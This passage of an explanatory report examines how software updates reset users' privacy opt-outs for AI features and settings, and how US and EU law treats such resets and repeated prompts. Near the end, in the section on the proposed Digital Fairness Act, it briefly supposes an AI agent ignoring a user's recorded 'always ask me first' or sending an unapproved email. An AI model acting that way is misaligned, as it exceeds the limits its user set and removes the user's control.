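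The pattern in the EU could mean that OpenAI handles European accounts differently, but a few comments are too small a sample to show it. The AI Downside suggests that the setting may reset after some app updates, account changes or lapsed subscriptions, which would explain why only some users were affected. The site is openly critical of AI companies, yet it found no evidence that OpenAI was turning the switch back on deliberately.

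OpenAI is in the best position to settle the question. If it logs each change to the setting, with the time and the program that made it, it could check the accounts of people who complained and tell them whether they themselves had turned the setting on. Without such a check, the reports justify an investigation but do not establish that a reset took place.

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, an opt-out applies to new conversations. A user who finds the model training setting back on and turns it off again may still have weeks of chats that the opt-out does not cover.

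### Settings backup in Windows 11

Unlike the other changes, the new default for settings backup in Windows 11 was announced in advance. Microsoft told administrators about it on 6 July 2026, before a release planned for the second half of the year. According to the announcement, the change does not override explicit policies, so it would not reverse any administrator's recorded opt-out.

Microsoft gave resilience as its reason. With a backup, an organisation can more easily restore people's settings, apps and list of Microsoft Store apps after it resets or replaces a computer. Microsoft left the restore function off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on. A computer could therefore begin storing backups before anyone in the organisation had decided to use them.

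The promise to respect explicit choices covers the administrator's policy. Microsoft told administrators that individual users could still turn backup off in the Windows Backup app or on the settings page. In the notice, it did not say what would happen to users who had already made that choice on a computer without a policy.

The default stays off in countries where the EU's Digital Markets Act applies and on some restricted government and private cloud systems. The notice gives no reason for these exceptions, but they show that Microsoft can ship the same version of Windows with backup off, so the default elsewhere is a choice rather than a technical requirement.

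### How strong the evidence is

The cases differ in how well anyone has established that they happened, how many people they affected and whether the company repaired them.

| Case | Best evidence | Known scale | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 10, 2015 | Company admission | "Extremely small number", no figure | Microsoft fixed the fault and promised to restore the settings |
| Siri recordings, 2021 | Company admission | Small portion of devices, no figure | Apple fixed the bug, turned the setting off and said it was deleting the audio |
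| Apple Intelligence, February 2025 | Two newsrooms reproduced it | Unknown; it varied by device | None announced in the coverage |
| Apple Intelligence, March 2025 | User reports, consistent with the February tests | Unknown; not every device | None announced in the coverage |
| Copilot, 2025 | One user report each for Windows and VS Code | Unknown | None reported |
| iOS 27 and macOS 27, 2026 | The switch is missing from the released software | Potentially everyone who had used the switch and upgraded | None by late November; outside developers offer workarounds |
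| ChatGPT, 2026 | Conflicting user reports | Unknown | OpenAI has not confirmed a fault |
| Windows 11 backup, 2026 | Company announcement | Eligible computers with no policy, outside the excluded regions | Not applicable; administrators can refuse |

Neither company that admitted a fault published a count of affected users. "Small" is hard to interpret for products of this size, because on a system with a billion devices, a bug that affects one in a thousand reaches a million.

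No published study appears to have measured how often updates reset users' choices. The closest research is about how hard it is to opt out in the first place. *Good Luck Opting Out* (Sherman, 2026), a study for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US research and advocacy group, examined how 38 companies handle requests to stop selling or sharing personal data. It found at least eight manipulative design patterns, such as making people fill in several separate forms and making deceptive statements about whether an opt-out had succeeded. The study documents these processes with archived web pages and screenshots, but someone who opts out successfully can still lose the opt-out later.

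To study resets, researchers would need to check the same settings repeatedly. They could set up a group of phones, computers and accounts, turn off a fixed list of features, and record each setting before and after every update. They would need devices in several countries and accounts on several plans, since the reports about ChatGPT and Apple Intelligence both describe uneven effects. They would also have to check between updates, because a company can change a setting from its own servers. The MacRumors test was a very small version of this, with four devices and one round of updates.

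Without such a study, the number of complaints is a poor guide to the number of resets. Complaints may undercount resets, because people can't report the ones they don't notice. The Siri bug affected real devices for months, and the public learned of it only because a journalist asked about an unexpected prompt. Complaints may also overcount resets, since some people who report one will have misremembered their choice. There is no good way to estimate which error is larger.

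### Bugs and decisions

Microsoft described its 2015 reset as a fault, and Apple described its 2021 reset as a bug. Both descriptions are credible because each problem affected only some users and each company corrected it within months. Apple also promised to delete the recordings, which would make little sense if it had opted people in to obtain them.

Apple deliberately removed the switch in iOS 27 and macOS 27. Testers complained in June, so Apple had about three months to restore it if the removal had been an oversight. Microsoft also deliberately chose the new backup default in Windows 11, and published it as a decision. It is less clear whether Apple meant to discard users' earlier refusals or nobody wrote the code to carry them over.

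The resets of early 2025 may have been partly deliberate and partly a mistake. Apple chose to design a welcome screen with a "Continue" button and no way to decline, which made it a dark pattern for anyone who did not want the features. Showing the screen to people who had already refused may have been a mistake, which would explain why it appeared on only some devices. Reports of a second round in March, after the press had covered the first, make that explanation somewhat less likely, but a company may need more than a month to find and fix a bug that affects only some devices.

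The Windows report about Copilot suggests a similar mixture. Microsoft chose to replace the app but may have overlooked people who relied on the old policy.

The direction of these resets does not prove intent, even though nearly all of them turned on something the company wanted people to use. Most of the settings were on by default, and software that loses a user's choice usually falls back to the default, so an accidental reset will tend to favour the company whenever the default does. Resets that turn features off are also underreported, because someone whose AI features stop working is more likely to turn them back on than to accuse the company of ignoring their wishes.

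Incentives can matter even when a setting changes by accident. One MacRumors reader suspected that Apple had never tested its February update on devices with Apple Intelligence turned off. There is no evidence for this, but a team could overlook such a bug. If a bug turns a popular feature off, the team responsible will quickly see usage fall and look for the cause. But the team may take a rise in usage for good news, so a bug that turns the feature on can last longer without anyone intending it to.

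A reversed opt-out affects the user the same way whatever caused it. Suppose two people refuse to let a company keep their voice recordings, and a bug reverses one refusal while a manager's decision reverses the other. The company now holds recordings from both people without their knowledge, and it will keep collecting more until they happen to open the right settings page. There they will see that the setting is on, but not whether a bug, a decision or their own forgotten tap turned it on. Both have to turn it off again and check it after the next update.

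## When overriding a user's choice is unlawful

Regulators and users who have challenged companies over lost opt-outs have mostly relied on general rules against deception, unfair practices and invasion of privacy, or on European consent rules. Only some of these rules require proof of intent, so the law may treat an accidental reset differently from a deliberate one. The remedies have changed how companies must behave in future, but have rarely restored the settings users lost.

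### Facebook's privacy changes of December 2009

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead or harm anyone.

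The FTC used both charges against Facebook. In December 2009, the company made certain information public for all users, including their profile picture, friend list and the pages they followed. About 586,000 users had blocked their friends' apps from seeing anything in their profile, and some 2.5 million had hidden their picture from people who found them through a search. The change overrode these choices, according to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Facebook, Inc* (2012). Facebook soon brought back a setting for the friend list, but moved it to a place where the FTC considered it "effectively hidden".

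Facebook notified users through a "Privacy Wizard" that everyone had to click through. For ten types of information, it let them choose between Facebook's recommendations and their "Old Settings". Its first page mentioned that some details, such as name and current city, would be public. It didn't explain that friend lists would become public too, even if the user had restricted them to friends. Someone who picked "Old Settings" every time would still have lost that restriction.

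The FTC alleged that Facebook deceived users by promising "more control" and the option of keeping their old settings without adequately disclosing which choices it would override. It also alleged that Facebook acted unfairly by applying its new rules, without users' informed consent, to information it had collected under the old ones. To show injury, the FTC said a public friend list could reveal someone's sexual orientation or political views to an employer.

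The unfairness charge is more useful against silent resets because it doesn't require a misleading statement. Even a company that describes a change accurately may not have obtained users' consent to it.

No court ruled on either charge, because Facebook settled. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (2012) records that the company did not admit breaking the law. Under the order, Facebook had to get a user's express consent before sharing information with others in a way that materially exceeded the user's privacy settings. It had to ask for this consent separately from its privacy policy. The order also required outside assessments of Facebook's privacy programme every two years for twenty years.

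According to eWeek's *Facebook Privacy Complaints Spur Call for FTC Investigation*, privacy groups had asked the FTC to make Facebook restore the earlier settings, but none of the order's ten parts required this. By 2012, the information had been public for more than two years, and restoring the settings could not have undone that exposure. It could still have hidden the friend lists of people who had never agreed to publish them.

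The financial penalty came later and for a different reason, after the government sued Facebook in July 2019 for breaking the 2012 order. When users shared posts only with friends, the apps those friends used could still access the posts unless the users found a separate opt-out. The US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) states that Facebook added a warning about this to its privacy page around the time of the settlement, then removed it four months after the order took effect. Some developers kept their access until June 2018.

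The government alleged that Facebook "knew or should have known" that it was violating the order, which is easier to prove than intent. Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty, which the FTC (2019) announced alongside new privacy restrictions. The penalty was about 9% of the company's 2018 revenue, and it went to the government rather than to users. The FTC generally can't impose a civil penalty for a company's first deceptive or unfair practice, so the 2009 override did not lead to a fine by itself.

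### Zoom's hidden component

The FTC's case against the video-calling company Zoom concerned an app that could return after the user had deleted it. Apple's Safari browser had begun asking users to confirm before a link opened another app. In July 2018, Zoom updated its Mac app with a small background program, ZoomOpener, that bypassed this prompt. A person who clicked a meeting link could then join with their camera on, unless they had changed Zoom's default video setting.

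ZoomOpener stayed on the computer after the user deleted Zoom. The FTC explains that if the user later clicked a meeting link or visited a website with an embedded Zoom meeting, ZoomOpener reinstalled the app without asking. It could restore the app but kept no removal marker to record that the user had refused it.

Zoom told users that the update was for "minor bug fixes", according to the FTC. The agency charged that these release notes were deceptive because they did not adequately disclose the new component or its effect on Safari's safeguard. It also charged that bypassing the safeguard was unfair because Zoom had neither obtained adequate consent nor added any protection to replace it. Zoom had designed the component to avoid the prompt, but the FTC did not need to prove that Zoom meant to harm users.

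The unfairness charge focused on the browser safeguard. The reinstallation was part of the facts, so the case only indirectly supports the view that ignoring an uninstall is unlawful in itself. An app that reinstalled itself without weakening the computer's security would be harder to challenge as unfair, because the FTC would have to identify another substantial injury.

The FTC's *Zoom Video Communications, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2020) describes a proposed settlement, so again no court ruled on the charges. Zoom agreed to run a security programme and not to misrepresent its privacy and security practices. Critics objected that the settlement gave users too little redress, according to the legal site LexBlog. Apple, not the FTC, had made the deletions effective. The FTC notes that Apple removed ZoomOpener from users' Macs through an automatic update in July 2019, more than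 a year before the settlement.

### Google's switch for app activity

In *Rodriguez v. Google*, the users' setting stayed off, but Google continued to collect data. The setting, an addition to Web & App Activity, covered activity in apps that use Google services, among other things. Many developers build a free Google tool into their apps to learn how people use them. The tool sent Google a record of a person's interactions with ads regardless of the setting. Google then checked the setting and, if it was off, stored the record under a device identifier, separately from the person's account.

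Google argued that the switch controlled only what it saved in a user's account. Judge Richard Seeborg found the descriptions of the setting ambiguous and sent the case to a jury (*Order Denying Google's Motion for Summary Judgment*, US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). He cited internal messages in which Google employees described the wording as "intentionally vague", because the truth "could sound alarming to users". In Google's favour, he recognised that the company had made significant efforts to keep the records separate from people's accounts, and that the users had no evidence that it built detailed marketing profiles from those records.

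The users brought three claims to trial, all under California law. For the two privacy claims, they had to prove that they reasonably expected privacy and that Google's conduct was highly offensive. For one of these, intrusion upon seclusion, they also had to prove that the intrusion was intentional. The third claim, under the state's computer-access law, depended partly on whether users had withdrawn permission to take their data by switching the setting off, and whether Google knew or should have known that they had.

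In September 2025, the jury found for the users on both privacy claims and awarded them about $425.7 million of the more than $31 billion they had sought. It rejected Google's defence that users had consented, but it also rejected the computer-access claim, so the verdict does not establish that an "off" switch withdraws permission under the computer-access law. Claims Journal's *Jury Rules Google Must Pay $425 Million in Class Action Over Privacy* (2025) reports that the jury found no malice and therefore awarded no punitive damages. That finding does not rule out that Google collected the data intentionally.

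The class had about 98 million members, and the judge awarded their lawyers $146.8 million, according to Law360's *'Exemplary Performance' Earns Google Users' Attys $146.8M*. After those fees, less than $3 would remain per person.

The users also asked the court to stop the collection, make Google delete the data and destroy any models built with it, and take $2.36 billion of the company's profits. Seeborg refused all of this in January 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Equitable Relief and Class Decertification* (2026) says that the collection was not illegal in itself, and that Google broke the law by misrepresenting it. After the trial, Google had changed its settings page to say that "regardless of these settings" it can collect data not associated with the user's account, and Seeborg reasoned that this cured the main problem.

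Google therefore complied by changing the setting's description instead of its behavior. Users received compensation for being misled, but turning the setting off still doesn't stop the collection they wanted to prevent. Google could also keep using the data it had already taken, since the judge considered the damages to cover that harm.

The users also argued that Google entered into a contract with them when they selected their privacy settings. That theory might have made the settings themselves binding, but the court dismissed the claim (Inside Class Actions, *Court Grants Dismissal of Wiretapping and Contract Claims*, 2022). A contract claim would have been useful against silent resets because a company can break a contract without intending to.

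Seeborg again refused to set the verdict aside, as MediaPost's *Judge Refuses To Toss $425M Privacy Verdict Against Google* (2026) reported on 1 September. Google filed a notice of appeal on 21 September, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026), so the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, will review the case.

Users who bring such a case also need evidence of what the company collected, and the company holds most of that evidence. In July 2026, a California judge dismissed a suit that accused Google of tracking private communications through its Gemini assistant, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend it. The plaintiffs had not been specific enough about the data Google had accessed or the harm they might suffer, according to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*.

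### Consent in European law

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, and consent is one of six. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person must give it through a clear action, so silence or a pre-ticked box doesn't count. People can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

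The company must also be able to prove that it has consent. If a reset turns a user's "off" into "on", the stored value doesn't prove consent, because the user took no action to produce it. This helps users who can't prove what they chose months ago, but not if the company relies on another legal basis, such as its legitimate interests. In that case the user can object, and the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

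The GDPR also requires data protection by design and by default. Companies must build safeguards into their products and, by default, use only the personal data they need for each purpose. Many accidental resets would then do less harm, because the default itself would protect privacy. A company can weaken this protection by defining its purpose broadly, such as "improving our services".

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published guidelines on deceptive design in social media in 2023. The guidelines describe patterns such as enabling the most invasive options by default and relying on people to leave them alone, or placing a control on a page where users wouldn't think to look for it, as Facebook did with the friend list. They aren't binding law, but they indicate how regulators interpret the GDPR.

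Regulators can order a company to stop using data or to delete it without proving intent. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the property company Deutsche Wohnen, that a regulator can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach.

#### The Windows 10 findings

The French and Dutch regulators investigated Windows 10 before the GDPR applied, under national laws that also required valid consent. France's regulator, the CNIL, carried out seven online inspections in 2016 and gave Microsoft three months to comply with French law, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *CNIL Serves Formal Notice to Microsoft* (2016). One of its objections was that Windows turned on the advertising ID by default without consent. The November 2015 update had reset this setting, among others, but the CNIL objected to the default, not the reset.

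By June 2017, the French authorities were praising Microsoft for cutting its data collection by up to half, according to eTeknix's *The Netherlands Rules Windows 10 Data Collection Illegal*. The cut may have helped users more than restoring individual settings, since it also benefited people who had never opened the settings page.

The Dutch regulator examined a case in which Windows users' choices were lost. Windows sends Microsoft telemetry, data about how the computer works and how people use it, and users could choose a basic or a full level. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch DPA* reports that some users who had chosen basic were on full after they installed the Creators Update, the large Windows update of spring 2017. Some of them may have accepted the recommended settings on the upgrade's privacy screen.

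In October 2017, the Dutch data protection authority concluded that Microsoft had not obtained valid consent, because it hadn't clearly explained what it collected and why, and because leaving preselected settings unchanged does not count as valid consent. It also found that Microsoft had failed to respect some users' existing choices, according to Neowin's *Windows 10 violates data protection law according to Dutch DPA*. The findings did not depend on whether Microsoft had meant to reverse anyone's choice.

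Microsoft disagreed, arguing that it informed users sufficiently and that telemetry was "highly technical" data that revealed little or nothing about them, as gHacks' *Microsoft butts heads with Dutch DPA over Windows 10 Privacy* reports. The regulator thought the data could produce an intrusive profile because it included the apps people used and the websites they visited in the Edge browser. Microsoft still told the regulator that it wanted to end all the violations. The regulator could have imposed a sanction if the violations had continued, according to a statement reproduced by OSnews.

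The remedy improved the choice users would be given in future. Microsoft changed the privacy screens in its April 2018 update, and the Dutch regulator acknowledged the improvement but later found new and potentially unlawful uses of data, according to Digital Trends' *Despite changes by Microsoft, Windows 10 might still be remotely spying*. Canada's regulator examined the same screens with help from the Dutch, and Microsoft agreed to ask for opt-in consent, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Microsoft to obtain opt-in consent, enhance transparency for Windows 10 privacy settings*. The published accounts of these cases do not mention any attempt by Microsoft to restore basic telemetry for people who had previously chosen it.

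### An accidental reset that the company soon repairs

Suppose an update turns voice recording back on for people who had refused it. The company finds the bug after a week, turns the setting off again, deletes the recordings and tells everyone affected.

The FTC could still call this deceptive without proving intent, but it would need to identify a misleading claim. The settings page now accurately displays "on", so the case would rest on the company's earlier promise, express or implied, to respect the user's choice. Unfairness would depend on the injury. A week of private conversations might be enough, but an unwanted button on the screen almost certainly wouldn't. The agency would have little reason to pursue the case, since the company has already done most of what a settlement would require.

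Intrusion upon seclusion is a poor fit, since a bug is not an intentional intrusion. That could change if the company learned of the bug and kept collecting recordings or using the ones it had, because its later conduct would be deliberate. The date employees discovered the bug would then be important evidence, as the internal messages were in *Rodriguez*.

Under the GDPR, if the company relied on consent, the recordings would be unlawful from the first day, and the repair would not change that. The regulator could impose a fine only if the company had been negligent. The company would have a weak defence if it had never tested the update on devices with the feature turned off, and a better one if it had tested carefully and missed a rare fault. Promptly deleting the recordings and giving notice would count in its favour when the regulator decided on a penalty.

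Apple's repair of the Siri bug fell short of this example, because the company did not promptly notify the people affected.

### A switch that no longer exists

If a company replaces a single "off" switch with several new controls and leaves them all on, it can't claim this was an accident, because it planned the redesign. But it can argue that the old choice has no exact equivalent in the new version.

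Facebook made a similar change in 2009. The deception charge in that case relied on the Wizard's promise of "more control" and "Old Settings", so a company could avoid that charge by clearly telling users that their old choices would end. It would still face the unfairness charge if it applied the new rules to data that users had shared under the old setting. That charge would be weaker against a feature that used only new data. Google cured its violation by changing its description, which suggests that US law gives users limited protection once a company has told them the truth.

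The 2012 order against Facebook has a similar limit. It required consent for sharing that exceeded the restrictions in a user's privacy settings, but Facebook could have argued that a deleted setting no longer restricted anything. The consent requirement also covered only sharing with others, so it would not have applied if Facebook had started using the same data for a new purpose of its own.

A company can also face legal claims if it moves only some users to a new version of a setting. In April 2018, Facebook told users that it would use facial recognition "if it is turned on", which implied that they had to opt in, but tens of millions of people still had an older version of the feature and had to opt out. The US Department of Justice alleged that this misrepresented users' control over their data. A company that keeps two versions of a setting therefore needs a description that is accurate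 for both.

European consent rules protect the user better here. Someone who refused the old feature has not consented to its replacement, even if the company has split the replacement into several controls. If the new feature needs consent, the company must ask for it and leave the feature off until the user agrees. Other rules determine how soon and how often the company may ask again.

The GDPR covers only personal data. After Apple removed its main switch for Apple Intelligence, for example, a regulator could examine the company's legal basis for processing AI requests on its servers. But someone who had used the switch only to save disk space would have to look for a remedy outside data protection law.

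## Rules on how long a refusal must be respected

Neither the US rules on deceptive practices nor the GDPR sets a waiting period after a refusal. A company that is refused today can ask again next week, although a regulator may object to the way it asks. Several newer laws in the EU and California are more specific about how soon a company may repeat a request or how widely an opt-out must apply. Each applies only to certain companies or certain uses of data, so often none of them covers an ordinary refusal of an AI feature.

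### Asking again in Europe

The Digital Services Act is the EU's law on companies that carry or host other people's content. Its Article 25 prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to decide freely. Online platforms are services that store what users post and show it to the public, such as social networks and online marketplaces. Operating systems and private note-taking apps don't qualify.

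The article mentions repeated asking but sets no limit on it. Its text, reproduced in Prighter's *Online interface design and organisation*, allows the European Commission to issue guidelines on how the ban applies to particular practices, including asking users to "make a choice where that choice has already been made". A regulator who objects to a re-prompt must still show that the prompt manipulated people or impaired their decisions.

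Article 25 also does not apply to practices already covered by the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law on how businesses treat consumers. A request to use someone's data falls under the GDPR, and most attempts to promote a product fall under the directive, so Article 25 covers few re-prompts. The directive bans "persistent and unwanted solicitations" by email and similar means, and the European Data Protection Board lists continuous prompting as a deceptive design, but neither sets a numerical limit. DSA Observatory's *Investigation* found that platforms still use manipulative design despite Article 25's ban.

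Under Article 5(2) of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), a "gatekeeper" needs consent before it combines personal data from different services or uses data from one service in another that it provides separately. If the user refuses or withdraws consent, the gatekeeper may not ask again "for the same purpose more than once" in a year. Gatekeepers are very large companies that the Commission has designated, such as Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet.

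Read literally, those words permit one repeat request at any time in the year, even the day after the refusal. Draft guidelines from 2025 on how the Act works with the GDPR are stricter. According to Digital Watch's *Public consultation*, they rule out repeated requests for the same purpose within a year, including slightly altered ones. Otherwise, a company could reword its question each month and call it new.

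The Act also protects some choices about defaults. Under Article 6(3), gatekeepers must let people uninstall most apps on their operating systems and easily change defaults that steer them to the gatekeeper's own products. The article does not state how long these changes must last, but Article 13 forbids gatekeepers from undermining these obligations through technical means or interface design. An update that reinstalled a removed app or restored the old default would be hard to reconcile with Article 13.

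In November 2025, the Commission proposed a fixed period for many other companies too. Its amendment to the GDPR covers consent to store or read personal data on someone's device, which is what most cookie banners ask for. After a refusal, a company would have to wait at least six months before asking again for the same purpose.

### Twelve months in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets people tell a business to stop selling or sharing their personal information. "Sharing" here means only passing data to another company so that it can target adverts based on what people do across different sites and apps. After an opt-out, the business must "wait for at least 12 months before requesting" permission to resume.

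The twelve-month limit applies only to when the business may ask again. The opt-out has no end date, so if the business asks in the thirteenth month and the user ignores the question, the refusal stands. A durable override should likewise treat silence as no change.

However, the opt-out doesn't cover a business's own use of the data. A company that trains its own AI model on its users' chats isn't selling or sharing them as the law defines those terms, so the twelve-month wait doesn't apply when a user refuses that use.

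### Opt-outs that stop at one device

In February 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a $2.75 million settlement with Disney, then the largest under the CCPA. The state alleged that Disney had not applied people's opt-outs to all the devices and streaming services linked to their accounts (ZwillGen, *California Attorney General Announces Largest CCPA Settlement to Date*, 2026).

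Disney offered several ways to opt out, and the state found fault with each. A switch in an app or on a website affected only the service the person was watching, and often only the device in use. An online form stopped sharing through Disney's own advertising system, but some outside advertising companies whose code Disney had built into its services kept receiving data. When a browser sent an automatic opt-out signal, Disney applied it only to that device, even if the user had signed in.

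A family with Disney+ and Hulu on a television, a tablet and two phones could therefore have had to opt out eight times. Bonta objected that "Businesses can't force people to go device-by-device or service-by-service" (quoted in Filimianova, 2026, *California Secures Record $2.75 Million Data Privacy Settlement With Disney*).

The lawyers Mushahwar and Wagner (2026), in *California Attorney General Secures Record CCPA Settlement*, draw a more general rule from the case. If a company can recognise a person across devices and services to make money from advertising, it must honour the person's opt-out across those same devices and services. This is a sensible test because it bases the company's duty on what its own technology can do. Disney can't plausibly argue that applying a phone opt-out to the living-room television is too difficult if it already connects the two to sell adverts.

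The settlement also requires Disney to report its progress every 60 days so the state can check that the repair happens. It isn't a court ruling on a disputed point, so other companies could still contest the rule. California has enforced the rule more than once. The Disney case came out of a 2024 review of streaming services, and in July 2025 the state reached a $1.55 million settlement with the health site Healthline over similar allegations, according to Duball, in *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date*.

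### A refusal the browser repeats

The signal that Disney applied too narrowly is usually Global Privacy Control. A user turns it on once in the browser or an extension. Each time it loads a page, the browser then sends the site a short line of text as a request not to sell or share the user's data. California's regulations require businesses that sell or share data to treat the signal as a valid opt-out for the browser and, if they know who the user is, for the person.

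This method stores the opt-out in the user's browser, so a website that loses its own record in a redesign receives the refusal again at the next visit. However, a browser update could reset the one setting that sends the refusal to every site. California has also partly addressed this risk. If a person stops sending the signal, a business may not treat its absence as permission to sell or share their data again.

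Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo already include a setting for sending an opt-out signal. From January 2027, a state law called the Opt Me Out Act requires every company that makes a browser to offer such a setting and make it easy to find and use. The law does not require the setting to be on by default. Since most people leave defaults alone, the law may mainly help those who care enough to look for the setting. It covers browsers but not phone operating systems, so it largely doesn't apply to apps.

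The EU has no equivalent in force, although the Commission's November 2025 proposal would require websites to respect machine-readable choices once technical standards exist. EFF's *Getting Digital Fairness Right* (2026) calls for recognition of signals from both browsers and mobile operating systems. It also recommends that the law treat a banner that overrides such a signal as unfair. Without that rule, a site could receive the refusal and immediately ask the visitor to reverse it.

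### Deleting the same data again

Data brokers sell information about people they have no direct dealings with. Until recently, Californians had to write to each broker separately to have their data deleted. The state's Delete Act created a platform where they can send one deletion request to every registered broker. The platform opened to the public in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests that August.

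After the first deletion, the law requires the broker to "delete all personal information of the consumer at least once every 45 days" and prohibits it from selling or sharing new information about that person in the meantime. Some data is exempt, such as certain public records.

Brokers buy data all the time, so a single deletion keeps someone's information out of their files for a few weeks at best. Suppose a broker deletes everything it holds about Elena on 1 September, then buys a shop's customer list with her new address on 20 September. If the law required only one deletion, the broker could keep the address until Elena found out and wrote again. Under the California rule, the broker must delete it by 16 October and can't sell it before then.

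To recognise Elena in the new list, the broker has to keep something that identifies her, in effect a removal marker. The platform supplies codes computed from details such as her email address, and the broker computes codes from its own records in the same way and looks for matches. The broker doesn't need to store the address itself. The method fails if the shop has a different email address for her, because the codes won't match.

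An app maker could use the same approach for settings by saving a list of what each user has refused, comparing it with the current values after every update, and correcting any setting that no longer matches. No law described here requires app makers to do this.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission published its proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) on 11 November 2026. The proposal would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every EU country. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the text may change a good deal. Companies would have 12 months to comply after it enters into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

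Article 10 of the proposal prohibits manipulative interfaces in nearly the same words as the Digital Services Act, but it applies to every business with an online interface for consumers, which would close the gap that the carve-out left. An annex lists ten dark patterns that would be illegal in all circumstances, so a regulator would not have to prove their effect on users. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) describes one of them as "repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions".

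Another item on the list covers designs that make the highlighted option seem like the only one, according to Dolejš's article in the Czech trade press, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. That sounds very much like the iPhone welcome screen with its single "Continue" button. The Commission could add patterns to the list without a new law, and settings that an update turns back on would be an obvious candidate.

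*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal also counts the decision to continue using a service as a commercial decision. This matters for AI features, which companies often promote without charging for them, because a company could not defend its pop-ups by saying that nobody had bought anything.

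#### Switches for addictive features

Article 17 would make companies provide an off switch for features that encourage compulsive use, such as endless scrolling and certain AI interactions. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission rejected having these features off by default for everyone, partly because this would disrupt business models and people's experience of the services, although 58% of the respondents who supported EU action in its consultation preferred an opt-in.

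The EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, argued that many adults like some of these features, such as streaks that count how many days in a row they have exercised or practised a language. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens in the Parliament, expects a new "stupid cookie banner" that asks people on every site which features they accept. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports both views.

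Van Sparrentak's worry about another cookie banner would be justified if the switch reset every few weeks, but setting it once is only a minor chore. Article 29 of the proposal may guard against such resets, because it bans any conduct that undermines compliance with the new rules. A company that supplied the switch and then let its updates undo it would probably violate that article.

#### AI agents and automated decisions

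Articles 26 and 27 deal with AI agents that make contracts for consumers, such as shopping assistants. On first use, the user would have to choose whether the agent asks before every contract, asks only in cases the user defines, such as purchases above a certain price, or never asks. According to Dolejš, the company must confirm the choice on a "durable medium", something the user can keep, like an email, and the user may change the choice at any time.

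The confirmation would let users prove what they had chosen, which users who complained about ChatGPT's training switch could not do. It would not ensure that the agent obeys, since the agent could stop asking even after an email has recorded "always ask me first". The articles also concern contracts, so they would not help a user whose agent sent an unapproved email to a colleague.

California's rules on automated decision-making apply to businesses that use automated systems to make significant decisions about people, in areas such as employment, housing, lending and healthcare. By 1 January 2027, these businesses must tell people in advance and, with several exceptions, let them opt out. The rules cover only technology that replaces or nearly replaces human judgment. An earlier draft also let people refuse the use of their data to train these systems, but the state's privacy agency dropped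 that right before adopting the rules in 2025. An assistant that summarises emails or suggests replies makes no significant decisions about people, so the rules give its users no right to opt out.

### The rules compared

| Law | Who must comply | What counts as a choice | How long it lasts | When the company may ask again | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms, except most small firms | A decision on the platform that older consumer and data protection law doesn't cover | No set period | No fixed limit, but repeated requests can amount to manipulation | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
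| Digital Markets Act, Article 5(2) | Designated gatekeepers | Refusing or withdrawing consent to combined use of data | Until the user consents | Once a year for the same purpose | 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for a repeated breach |
| CCPA | Larger businesses, and those that trade heavily in data | An opt-out of sale or sharing, including a browser signal | Until the user agrees again | After 12 months | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional |
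| Delete Act | Data brokers | One request on the state's platform | Until the user cancels it; the broker deletes again at least every 45 days | Not addressed | $200 per request for each day of delay |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Any business with an online interface for EU consumers | A consumer's decision, such as declining an offer | Depends on the final text | The blacklist bans repeated attempts to reverse a decision | 6% of worldwide turnover in cases the Commission handles |

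### One declined assistant, eleven more offers

A photo-sharing app adds an AI assistant in January. A user presses "No thanks". The app updates every month, and each update shows the same full-screen offer, so the user has to refuse eleven more times by December.

The app counts as an online platform under the Digital Services Act if people use it to publish their photos. Article 25 of the Act describes practices like showing full-screen prompts after a clear refusal. But the company would reply that it is promoting a product to consumers, which puts the prompts under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. A regulator could pursue the company under that directive, but would have to argue about how much pressure eleven screens put on an average person.

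The Digital Markets Act protects the person only if the app belongs to a gatekeeper and the offer includes a request to combine data, for example to let a separately provided assistant use the person's photos. In that case, all eleven repeats would break the rule on the strict reading, and ten would on the literal reading. If the assistant uses nothing from outside the app, Article 5(2) does not apply and the company may ask every month.

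California's result depends on a similar detail. Declining an assistant isn't an opt-out of sale or sharing, so the company can repeat the bare offer as often as it likes. The company would break the law if the person had already opted out of sharing and the screen also asked for permission to pass their chats to an advertising partner. Global Privacy Control would block the data transfer in that case, but the screen would still appear. The Delete Act is irrelevant because the app has a direct relationship with its user.

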